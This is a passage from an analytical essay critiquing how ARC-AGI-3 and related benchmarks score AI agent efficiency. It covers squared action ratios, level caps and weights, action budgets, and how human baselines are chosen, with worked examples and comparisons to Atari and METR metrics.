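where F is the average number of steps on failed tasks and M is the most steps the agent may take. The best agent finished 41.4% of the tasks, but its WES was only 15.6%.

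Abhyankar and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that even the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The two figures are a leading agent's success rate divided by its WES under two ways of counting steps, so they include the penalty for failed tasks. If the agent used half its allowed steps on a typical failure, for example, its WES<sup>+</sup> would be about 31%. Its average efficiency on the tasks it finished would be about 75%, much better than the two figures imply.

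The penalty also depends on the step limit, which differs between agents. An agent that gives up after an average of 40 steps keeps 20% of its WES<sup>+</sup> if its limit is 50 steps, and 60% if its limit is 100. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own limit, because agents with higher limits may take more steps. But raising the limit from 50 to 100 triples the score of an agent that would have stopped at the same point anyway.

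Benchmark designers also have to choose what counts as a step. Clicking on a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling the column could count as three actions, or as one group that needs only a single look at the screen. The spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups. When Abhyankar and colleagues used groups as the baseline, the best agent's WES fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this problem because agents and people have the same few keys and clicks, and each turn is one action.

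### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

*ARC-AGI-3* argues for counting actions because the measure works equally well for people and machines, fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards, and it penalises agents that try everything. Trying everything was a problem in the trial competition. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning agent, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which moves would change the screen and explored with those. It finished 18 levels with 255,964 actions, about 14,000 per completed level, and a completion score would have given it full credit for all 18.

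For each level the agent finishes, the rule divides the human baseline, h, by the number of actions the agent took, a. The baseline is the upper-median number of actions among people who finished the level on their first attempt at the game. An agent can beat this baseline because it includes the moves ordinary players made while learning the rules, whereas SPL compares a robot with a perfect route.

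ARC Prize compares actions level by level because levels differ in length. In the game vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five. If the rule compared totals for the whole game, a 10% loss of efficiency on level 6 would outweigh everything the agent did on level 1. Separate scores also show where an agent is weak, and they prevent actions saved on one level from offsetting extra actions on another.

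The rule then squares the ratio, so an agent that takes 13 actions against a baseline of 10 scores 59% on the level. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a plain ratio would do too little to separate near-human play from clearly worse play, because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit.

This is right for agents near the human level. The gap between 13 and 20 actions is 27 points under a plain ratio and 34 points after squaring. But the gap between 30 and 40 actions shrinks from 8 points to 5, so squaring makes weak agents harder to tell apart, much as all-or-nothing scoring does. The argument also supports any exponent above 1, so it gives no reason to choose 2 over 1.5 or 3.

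A more basic objection is that the official prompt gives winning as the goal and doesn't mention the number of actions. A model may therefore lose points for a few careful extra moves that it had no reason to avoid.

ARC Prize caps each level score at 1.15 to keep one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Without the cap, if the baseline were 20 actions and an agent found a bug that finished the level in two, the ratio would be 10 and the level score would be its square, 100.

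Until April 2026 the cap was 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one could still finish below 100%, because the strong levels could not make up for the weak one. The higher cap lets good levels partly compensate for a bad one.

Each level's weight equals its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. ARC Prize gives the early levels less weight because they are deliberately easy and an agent can sometimes finish them by chance. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* uses five levels, but the public games have between six and ten. The last level has 29% of the total weight in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level one.

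A level's position is only a rough guide to its difficulty. In the public game cd82, two of the 11 players got no further than level 2, while most of those who got past it finished the game. The main obstacle for people was near the start, where the weights are low.

If level scores can exceed 1, very efficient play on early levels could make up for later levels that the agent never finished. Without a cap, an agent that finished the first four of five levels with 1.15 on each would get 76.7%. A completion cap therefore limits the score for a game to the finished levels' share of the total weight, which in this example is 10/15, or 66.7%. ARC Prize's stated aim is that finishing more levels should always be rewarded.

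For a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k, the whole calculation is

S<sub>l</sub> = min[ 1.15, (h<sub>l</sub> / a<sub>l</sub>)<sup>2</sup> ] for each finished level l, and 0 for the rest;

E = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), Σ l × S<sub>l</sub> / (1 + … + n) ].

The benchmark score is the unweighted mean of E over all the games. ARC Prize gives reasons for each of its other choices but not for this one.

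### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 20, 40 and 50 actions, and an agent finishes them in 10, 40, 25, 30 and 100.

| Level | Human | Agent | Ratio | Squared | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
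| 4 | 40 | 30 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 4 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Total | 140 | 205 | | | | 15 | 9.27 |

The score is 9.27 / 15, or 61.8%. The agent finished every level, so the completion cap is 100% and doesn't lower the score. The agent took twice as many actions as the human on both level 2 and level 5, but it lost 10 percentage points on level 2 and 25 on level 5. It played level 4 excellently, but gained only 4 percentage points more than it would have by matching the human.

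The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, min(1.15, h/a)<sup>2</sup>, caps the ratio before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.15<sup>2</sup>, or 1.3225. Level 4 would then contribute 5.29 instead of 4.60, and the game would score 66.4%.

The lower figure is very probably correct. ARC Prize's documentation gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level, and the text beside the printed formula gives the range of level scores as 0% to 115%. The release notes for ARC Prize's scoring toolkit also describe the April change as raising the cap on the level score from 100% to 115%. The only evidence for the higher figure is the formula itself and a sentence in *ARC-AGI-3* that applies the cap to "per-level efficiency", which could mean the ratio.

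The two versions agree unless an agent uses at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline on some level. The difference therefore hardly mattered when leading models scored below 1%, but it matters near the top of the scale. If an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take more actions than the human on the last level and still score 100% for the game. The documented rule allows about 20% more actions, and the printed formula would allow about 68% more.

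A perfect score means less than ARC Prize has said. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that 100% means the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level of every game. That was true under the old cap, but the same article announces the new one, which is meant to let strong levels make up for a weak one. The 100.00% listed for GPT-6.2 shows that it finished every level, because the completion cap would otherwise have kept its score below 100%, but it may still have been slower than people on some levels.

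The rule has also changed enough to make old scores hard to compare with new ones. The August 2025 framework used plain ratios and gave no extra weight to later levels. With each level capped at 100%, it would have given the agent in the example 76%. The squaring and the level weights, which the toolkit's release notes date to 9 March 2026, would have reduced the score to 57.8%. The higher cap, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates to 14 April, raises it to 61.8% if the baselines stay the same.

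The April update, which also made the human baseline easier to match, raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The March changes are more likely to mislead readers who compare scores from before and after them. StochasticGoose scored 12.58% in the 2025 trial and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% at the 2026 launch, but the launch used a harsher formula and different games.

### What the rule leaves free

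SPL does not count a robot's turning on the spot, and ARC-AGI-3 does not count an agent's reasoning or tool use. ARC-AGI-3 does count the *undo* command, so an agent that tries a move and takes it back uses two actions, while one that can predict the result by reasoning or running a program uses none.

Efficiency weighting favours agents that do most of their exploring outside the game. Such an agent can write a program that imitates the game, check the program against the frames it has already seen, and search it for a winning sequence. It then plays only that sequence. The agent can simulate thousands of moves without lowering its score, but every real move that teaches it nothing does lower it.

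Several agents now work roughly like this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which can build and test an executable model of a game and use it for planning. Tycho scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, for $2,986. Another listed agent, Retrodict, must show that its theory of the rules reproduces the recorded history before it takes any more real actions.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that an agent learns a lot from little experience, reasoning shouldn't count against the agent, because thinking harder about the same frames adds no experience. People's thinking wasn't counted either, though they had at most 30 minutes per game and couldn't run a simulation of it. If the score is meant to show that the agent uses resources overall as efficiently as a person, the action count leaves out most of what the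 agent uses. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the action count as a proxy for time and computation, but it can't serve as one, because an agent can take fewer actions by using more of both.

ARC Prize partly makes up for this by plotting each leaderboard score against the cost of the run. Two agents with the same RHAE can then appear far apart on the chart, and readers can decide how much a saved action is worth.

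## When efficiency rules put the more capable agent lower

Suppose two agents play a five-level game under the ARC-AGI-3 rule, which squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions on each level. Agent A finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Agent B matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth. A scores (1/2)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. B earns full marks on levels that carry 6 of the 15 units of weight, so it scores 40% and ranks above A, even though only A finished the game.

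B ranks above A because the rule squares the ratio. If the rule raised it to some other power p, A would score (1/2)<sup>p</sup> and B would still score 40%, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The two scores are equal when 2<sup>p</sup> = 2.5, so p = ln 2.5 / ln 2, or about 1.32. A ranks first if p is below that value, and B ranks first if it is above. ARC Prize's argument for squaring gives no reason to prefer a power above 1.32 to one below it.

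Nor does A have to be very wasteful to lose. With squaring, it falls behind an agent that plays at the human baseline and then gets stuck as soon as its own action count passes these limits:

| Levels B finishes, at the human baseline | B's score | A wins the game but scores less if it uses more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 3.87 times the human actions |
| 2 | 20.0% | 2.24 times |
| 3 | 40.0% | 1.58 times |
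| 4 | 66.7% | 1.22 times |

ARC Prize aims to always reward finishing further levels. The rule therefore achieves this only within a single agent's run, where finishing another level never lowers the score. An agent that finishes more levels than another can still score lower.

Whether A or B should rank higher depends on how many actions are available. With the baselines from the earlier worked example (10, 20, 20, 40 and 50 actions), B finishes its three levels after 10, 30 and 50 actions in total, and A finishes its five after 20, 60, 100, 180 and 280. With fewer than 100 actions, B gets at least as far as A. They are level from 100 to 179, and A is ahead from 180 onwards. Ranking B first therefore suits a claim about work in which every action is expensive or dangerous, such as experiments that use up a scarce sample, but A should rank first if the claim is that an agent can work out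 an unfamiliar game.

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how efficiently an agent learns, and A learned more efficiently than B on the two levels with the most weight. B never learned level 4. If the test stopped B there after five times the human baseline, B used 200 actions on a level that A learned and finished in 80.

Something similar happened with two real agents built on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares the Continual Harness and Hermes harnesses on the 25 public games. Both let the model write code and save what it had learned. Hermes finished 70 levels and scored 8.25%, while Continual Harness finished 64 and scored 20.54%. On the levels they finished, Hermes took an average of 15.30 times as many actions as humans, and Continual Harness took 1.48 times as many.

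Hermes and Continual Harness had different stopping rules, so Hermes's six extra levels don't show that it was the more capable agent. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it passed five times the human baseline on a level, 5,000 actions in total, or $100, while Hermes could take 10,000 actions. Continual Harness might have finished the same levels under looser limits.

### What happens at the action budget

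ARC Prize's own tests also limit the number of actions. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that testing a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so if the human median for a level is n actions, the agent "is terminated after 5n actions". The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because squaring leaves little credit for a late finish. An agent that finishes on its last allowed action earns (1/5)<sup>2</sup>, or 4%, of the level's weight, and a slower one would earn less.

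That reasoning covers the credit for the level itself, but an agent can't reach level 3 without finishing level 2. Suppose that an agent needs six times the human actions on one level and matches the human baseline on the other four:

| Slow level | Score without a budget | Score if the budget ends the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 40.0% |
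| 5 | 67.6% | 66.7% |

The effect is negligible only on the last level. An agent that is slow to grasp the basic idea on level 2 and then plays as well as a person would lose 80 percentage points. If the tester moved the agent on to the next level instead, the agent would lose at most 0.9 points, and ARC Prize would be right that the effect is negligible.

Reaching the budget limit probably ends the whole game. The wording in *ARC-AGI-3* suggests this, and the scoring formula assumes that an agent that has finished k levels has finished the first k, so it can't have skipped one. Karten applied the same multiple and stopped the whole game. But the wording isn't conclusive, and neither ARC Prize's testing policy nor its guide to the test software, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, explains what happens at the limit, so the only way to be sure is to check the published code.

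Unlike the agents, the human testers had no limit on actions, only a limit of 30 minutes per game, so someone who used a great many actions on level 2 could still win. If the aim is to compare an agent with a person who is new to a game, this difference matters more than a few points of efficiency. A fairer budget would cover the whole game, so that an agent that used many actions early could make up for it on later levels. The maximum number of actions would not increase, since the limits for the separate levels already add up to five times the human total.

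A spending limit could end runs early in the same way. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the foundation evidently did not apply the cap to GPT-6 Astra, whose listed runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

### An objective that the prompt leaves out

The official prompt mentions winning but not the number of actions, so a model may have good reason to use extra moves. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and a model uses 25 because it tests a rule five more times before relying on it, its score for the level falls to 64%.

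The human testers were in much the same position. ARC Prize gave them the same prompt and told them which actions were available, but did not tell them that this was an AI benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each tester was paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions. The baseline therefore comes from people who were also trying to win and had not been told to use fewer actions, which makes the comparison much fairer than if they had been trying to use as few as possible.

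Even with the same instructions, a person and a model can have different incentives. A tester who worked slowly would solve fewer games before the session ended, and pressing keys takes some effort. A model has no other game waiting and does not get tired. Testers weren't paid for efficiency, but some still restarted levels they had already worked out so they could finish them more efficiently. Time pressure can also make people less efficient, since someone in a hurry may try things at random when a minute's thought would have saved ten moves. It isn't obvious whether the testers' incentives made the baseline harder or easier to match.

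The omission matters more when the score is used to compare two models. One may habitually check everything while the other commits to its first theory, and the rule treats this difference in habit as a difference in learning ability. Testers could measure the effect by running each model twice, once with the current prompt and once with an added sentence saying that the number of actions affects the score. If a model took far fewer actions the second time and still completed as many levels, its first score understated what it could do.

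### Bad luck on an early choice

A player can also waste actions through bad luck. ARC Prize found at least one level where an early choice could rule out the lowest possible action count, and nothing on the screen showed which choice was right. The human baseline at the time came from the second-best tester, who had probably guessed correctly.

A level might have two corridors that look identical. The correct one leads to the exit in 10 actions, and trying the wrong one first adds another 10. Against a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that guesses correctly scores 100%, while an equally good agent that guesses wrong scores 25%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken widens the gap, since the plain ratio would give the second agent 50%.

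In April 2026, ARC Prize moved the baseline to the upper-median tester, partly for this reason. If ten people finish the level and five of them guess wrong, the baseline becomes 20 actions. The unlucky agent then scores 100% and the lucky one scores 115%, the maximum for a level. The gap shrinks from 75 points to 15.

However, the repair also depends on luck. If six or more of the ten testers guess right, the baseline is 10 actions again and the gap returns to 75 points. If each tester has an even chance of guessing right, that would happen about 38% of the time. Changing the level so that the player can see which way to go would be more reliable.

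### Why not simply count finished levels?

The penalty is there to discourage agents from trying everything, which was common in the trial competition of summer 2025. ARC Prize received 12 entries and ran eight of them on three private games. ARC Prize published these results:

| Agent | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
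| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

ARC Prize classed the four agents that finished the most levels as "smart random". One of them, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had seen and stopped trying moves that led in circles or changed nothing. Whenever it made progress, it trained a small network to rank moves by how close they seemed to bring it to the next success. Fluxonian, which used a language model, finished only five levels but came second on efficiency.

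The table contains several reversals like the one between A and B, even though the scoring rule at the time used plain ratios. Tomas Engine crashed often and finished one level, yet it outscored an agent that finished 12. This result is defensible if the benchmark is meant to measure how much an agent learns from each move, because finishing 12 levels in hundreds of thousands of moves is poor evidence of learning.

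Squaring strengthens this defence because an agent can no longer build up a respectable score from many very slow wins. If the levels have equal weight, ten levels finished at a tenth of human efficiency earn as much under a plain ratio as one finished at the human baseline. After squaring, it would take a hundred such levels to match that one.

StochasticGoose, a search-based agent, still won the contest despite the penalty. If it had taken its average of about 14,000 actions on every level, it would have scored below 1%, even against baselines of 100 actions. Most of its 12.58% must therefore have come from levels that it finished much faster. ARC Prize concluded that some of the trial games were too easy for random search. No exponent can correct for a level that an agent can finish with a few lucky clicks, so the designers have to make such levels rare.

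The action budget already excludes most blind search. A person finishes the first level of vc33 in fewer than five actions, so an agent may use fewer than 25. StochasticGoose began that game with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing. Under the official budget, it would have run out of actions before finishing the level, whatever the scoring formula. This weakens the case for a penalty as severe as squaring. With the budget in place, the penalty mainly separates agents that take up to five times as many actions as a person, and those agents are not searching blindly.

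An alternative is to keep the budget but give half the credit for completion, as TheAgentCompany does for finished tasks. With the same level weights, A would score 62.5% and B 40%. The score would still favour efficient play, but an agent that won the whole game within the budget would no longer rank below one that finished three levels at the human baseline.

The trial contest also had an unstated objective. In *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, ARC Prize asked entrants to build an agent that completed "the most levels possible", with the number of actions as a tie-breaker, but the published scores measured efficiency. Blind Squirrel still won second prize, although it scored lower than Fluxonian, which had completed fewer levels. ARC Prize later promised to distinguish between "games completed", "levels completed" and "score".

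### Did the early models fail or just play slowly?

The leading models in the launch table of *ARC-AGI-3* scored below 1% and failed to finish the vast majority of levels by weight. Such low scores would be badly misleading if the models had finished most of the games at ten times the human action count, but the action budget lets us rule this out. Every level finished within the budget earns at least 4% of its weight, so the weighted share of levels an agent finished is at most 25 times its score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the table, scored 0.50%, so it finished at most 12.5% of the levels by weight. Grok-4.20 scored 0.10% and finished at most 2.5%.

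The score is less informative about the easy early levels. In a six-level game, the first level carries 4.8% of the weight. If all the games had six levels, Opus 4.6 could have scored 0.50% by finishing the first level at human efficiency in about one game in ten, or by finishing it in every game with about three times as many actions as a human. Only a count of finished levels would distinguish these two quite different agents.

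The models' ranking also changes easily when scores are this low. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok-4.20. The April paper puts Opus first and Gemini second. ARC Prize made the baseline easier between the two reports, but that change alone can hardly explain Grok's rise from 0.00% to 0.10%, since baselines would have had to more than triple. Some of the runs probably differed too.

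Recordings of play show more directly what went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize used coding agents to search 160 recordings and reasoning traces for common mistakes, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus saw by its sixth move that it could rotate a container and dip it in paint, but never worked out that it should use these actions to copy the pattern in the corner. In other games, the models mistook what they saw for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and played accordingly.

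Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite its mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets until the run ended. It scored 2.04% for the game.

That score is low mainly because Opus left levels unfinished, and only slightly because it took extra actions. The game has seven levels, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight, or 3.57%. Opus therefore lost about 1.5 points through extra actions on level 1 and 96.4 points through the levels it never finished. In ar25, which has eight levels, it scored 0.15%, which implies that it took about 4.3 times the human number of actions on level 1, close to the limit. Even so, it lost only 2.6 points through extra actions, compared with 97.2 through unfinished levels.

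### Grasping a game or failing it

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models would eventually learn to finish the games but would still need much more exploration than a person. But by September 2026, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The model ran at the highest reasoning setting, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves.

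Astra wrote itself compact, algebra-like notes recording where objects were, how they moved and which steps to take next. One note listed three changes to make in order, including retracting one coloured mechanism to length 2. A player who can plan this way has little need to experiment. Astra also kept its action count low without being told to, so the objection about the unstated objective is weak in its case.

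The choice of exponent hardly matters for models this capable. An agent that needs half as many actions as a human has a ratio of 2, so it reaches the level's maximum score of 115% whether or not the rule squares the ratio. The exponent would change Astra's score only on the few levels where it needed more actions than people did.

ARC Prize describes a "binary-like pattern" among leading models. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, and otherwise it fails. If so, the question of how to rank A against B seldom arises among these models, because few of them play like A. A model that either grasps a game or fails it would also score nearly the same under a much gentler formula. *momom2's shortform* had attributed a similar effect to the formula, arguing that it made the benchmark close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches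 the best human. That overstates the formula's effect, since an agent that takes twice the baseline still gets 25% and the baseline is now a median.

Part of the pattern may still come from the test. An agent that needs six times the human actions to understand a level is cut off before it can finish, so it is recorded as a failure. Karten's results for Hermes suggest that some agents do succeed this slowly. The cutoff can hardly affect Astra's results, since Astra finished nearly everything, but it could make weaker models look more all-or-nothing than they are.

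Scores in the middle of the scale need the most care to interpret. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% and beat five public games that no model had beaten before, which is consistent with mastering some games and failing others. But an agent could also score about 30% by finishing every game with 1.8 times as many actions as a human. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the software company Symbolica, gives more of the detail needed to interpret its agent's score. The agent scored 36.08% on the public games under the original March rule, but it finished 113 of 182 levels, or 62%, and won 7 of the 25 games, or 28%.

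## Human performance as the yardstick

Symbolica's 36% on ARC-AGI-3 is a percentage of a human result, as are many scores for game-playing agents. Raw results need a conversion like this because 300 points may be excellent in one game and dismal in another. Dividing by what people achieved puts every game on the same scale. But a score can then change because the designers chose different people for the comparison, even if the agent stays the same.

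### Beginners and record holders

The best-known conversion comes from research on old Atari console games. If "agent", "human" and "random" are the points that each kind of player earns in a game, then

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

A human-normalized score puts random play at 0% and the human at 100%. If random button presses earn 100 points, the human 1,100 and the agent 2,100, the agent scores 200%. Subtracting the random score removes the points that take no skill. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't subtract a random score, because its designers tried to build games that random play can't win.

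The formula can produce extreme scores when the human barely beats random play. If random play earned 100 points and the human earned 110, an agent with 200 points would score 1,000%. A few games like this can dominate an average. Rainbow, a leading learning program of the late 2010s, had a mean score of about 800% across the Atari games but a median of about 200%.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected that the human in the formula was a beginner. A score of 200% therefore doesn't show twice the skill of a good player. They put world records for 58 of the games through the usual formula, and the median was about 4,400%. When they used the records as the baseline, Rainbow's median fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. In the example above, using a record of 50,100 points as the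 baseline would lower the agent's score from 200% to 4%.

Part of this gap could have come from playing time, since record holders played for hours while researchers usually stopped an agent after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues tested this by retraining Rainbow under stricter conditions. Its median was 2.83% without a time limit and 2.61% with the 30-minute limit, so the limit explains very little of the gap. The dispute continued after researchers announced that an agent had beaten the standard baseline in all of the usual 57 games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that such agents were still far from superhuman and that only world records could show otherwise.

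I would not read this as a case for always using the toughest baseline available.

A world record is the best result anyone has submitted, often after long practice, so it is a suitable yardstick for claims that an agent is superhuman, while a beginner's score is enough to test whether an agent can play at all. Neither comparison shows much about learning speed, because an agent may train for a very long time before it is scored. Rainbow, for example, trained on 200 million frames of each game, or more than 900 hours of play. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure learning, so ARC Prize compares an agent's first run at a game with a person's first run.

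### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize already had recordings of people playing its trial games online. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, ARC Prize decided not to use them for scoring because someone might have played anonymously before logging in, which would make a second run look like a first. It instead planned a controlled study of more than 200 people, which grew to more than twice that size.

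The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco, where ARC Prize held small sessions three days a week. They varied in age, education, income and occupation, though ARC Prize did not try to match them to the wider population. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, long enough for about nine games. After 20 minutes on one game, staff asked the player to wrap up, and after 30 minutes they ended the attempt. Each person had one attempt per game and could restart the current level but not return to a finished one.

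A few people raced through the games, dropping the hard ones to look for easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentives. The players may have understood the incentives, since someone who earns a fixed fee plus $5 per win should move on from a hard game.

*ARC-AGI-3* also defines an attempt as more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes of play. Someone who quit after ten actions therefore doesn't count as a failure. Read literally, the definition also excludes anyone who reached the 30-minute cutoff. These rules probably make people look somewhat more successful than they were.

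ARC Prize has published three totals for the number of participants: 458 in its article on the human data, 486 in *ARC-AGI-3*, and "approximately 500" in September 2026. These differences are too small to matter much. The larger discrepancy is between the 2,893 attempts recorded in the paper and the nearly 4,400 that 486 people would make if they played nine games each. Excluded sessions and very short plays may explain the gap, but they would make up about a third of all plays, and the number of failures among them would affect any estimate of human performance.

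### From the second-best player to the median

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its human baseline from the second-best participant's action count to the upper median, which could raise an agent's score on a level considerably. If five people finished a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions, the baseline would rise from 24 to 30, and an agent that took 40 actions would score 56% instead of 36%.

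ARC Prize wanted the baseline to depend less on one lucky run, but the new rule often picks the same player as the old one. The second-best player is the median when three people finish a level, and the upper median, meaning the one who took more actions, when two do. The last level had so few finishers in five of the 25 public games (bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15). In those games, the last level counts most but has the baseline most exposed to luck.

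ARC Prize reports that the April changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for people as well as AI. A rise that small is unsurprising for AI agents, which finished hardly any levels. It is odd for people, because a median player who needed 20% more actions than the second-best would have gone from 69% to 100% on that level. ARC Prize doesn't say whose scores it averaged, so the half point is only weak evidence that the choice of baseline makes little difference.

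The baseline also doesn't describe any one person, since the median player on level 2 may be the slowest on level 5. Perhaps nobody matched it on every level of a game.

### Every game solved, most attempts unsuccessful

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two participants, working independently, finished each one. This could be true even if most people failed most of the games. If only one person in five can finish a game, a panel of ten would still include at least two finishers about 62% of the time. ARC Prize also revised games that failed this test, so a hard game could get more than one chance to pass.

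momom2 criticised the paper for not analysing how participants usually performed. ARC Prize's table for the public games gives part of the answer. It lists 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) finished the game. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight only raises the figure to 45%. Completion rates varied widely by game, from all ten players on r11l to two of 14 on bp35.

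Many of the others finished a large share of the levels. *ARC-AGI-3* counts 1,614 finished levels in the public games, about 63% of the levels those players would have finished if they had all won.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average participant scores 48% on the public games under the benchmark's own rule. OpenAI based this on the published recordings but doesn't explain the calculation.

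The figure is believable. ARC Prize's table shows how far each player got in the five public games that had exactly ten players, so the completion cap gives the highest score each person could have earned. These maximums average 67%. Actual scores would be lower if players took extra actions, and people found these five games easier than most.

The three results can all be true of the same game. Suppose ten people play a game with five levels. Four finish it and average 90%, losing some credit for extra actions. The other six match the baseline on two levels and then stop, which earns them 20% each. The game counts as solvable by humans, 40% of the players solved it, and the average score is 48%.

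An agent's score looks different depending on which human baseline it is compared with. In OpenAI's test with its preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which seems poor against a human score of 100% but is about four fifths of the average participant's 48%. The human average was also below 100% on the previous benchmark in the series. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, gives an average of 60%, although at least two people had solved every task.

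However, the 42% probably understates what people can do, because it depends on patience as well as ability. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, ending well before staff asked players to wrap up. Most people who failed evidently gave up, perhaps to try for $5 in an easier game. With more time and a larger reward, some of them would surely have won.

### Leaving out the people who never finished

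ARC Prize takes the median only among players who completed the level, which makes the baseline much stricter than it sounds. Suppose ten people try a game and four finish its last level, in 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions. The upper median is 60. If the other six counted too, the median player would be someone who never finished, so there would be no action count to use as a baseline. An agent that finished in 120 actions would have done better than six of the ten participants, but it would score 25% on the level.

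This is a common situation. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished the last level.

The baseline also becomes stricter as a game goes on. Nearly everyone contributes to the median on an easy first level, but only players who completed levels 1 to 4 can contribute to the median on level 5. They are likely to be the better or more persistent players. Later levels have higher weights, so the score depends most on the comparison with these players.

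Leaving out unfinished levels is reasonable because nobody knows how many actions those players would have needed. Counting the actions they took before giving up would be worse, since someone who quit after 31 actions would look very efficient. The finishers' median is a sensible target for efficient learning, but a score of 100% means roughly "as efficient as the middle player among those who succeeded". Calling this "human-level" without that qualification encourages readers to picture the average person.

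ARC Prize could keep the baseline and also report the percentage of participants who scored lower than the agent on the same games. Most readers want to know how the agent compares with people, and this percentage would show that while counting the people who failed.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Human results can also measure how hard a task is, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses them this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a task takes humans when an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the agent itself takes.

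METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each agent, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to that time, t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(α − β ln t)</sup>).

The constant α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when α = β ln t, so the horizon is e<sup>α/β</sup>.

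An error in the human results has different effects under the two methods. If METR had underestimated every human time by half, correcting the mistake would double every agent's horizon, but the ranking of agents and the rate at which horizons grow would stay the same. If ARC Prize doubled every baseline, each level score would quadruple, up to the 115% maximum. An agent with 25% on every level would rise to 100%, while one already at the maximum would gain nothing, so the gap between their level scores would shrink from 90 percentage points to 15.

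METR and ARC Prize also tested different kinds of people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its participants are skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, whereas ARC Prize never asked its participants to use fewer actions. But METR's professionals start each task without prior context, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

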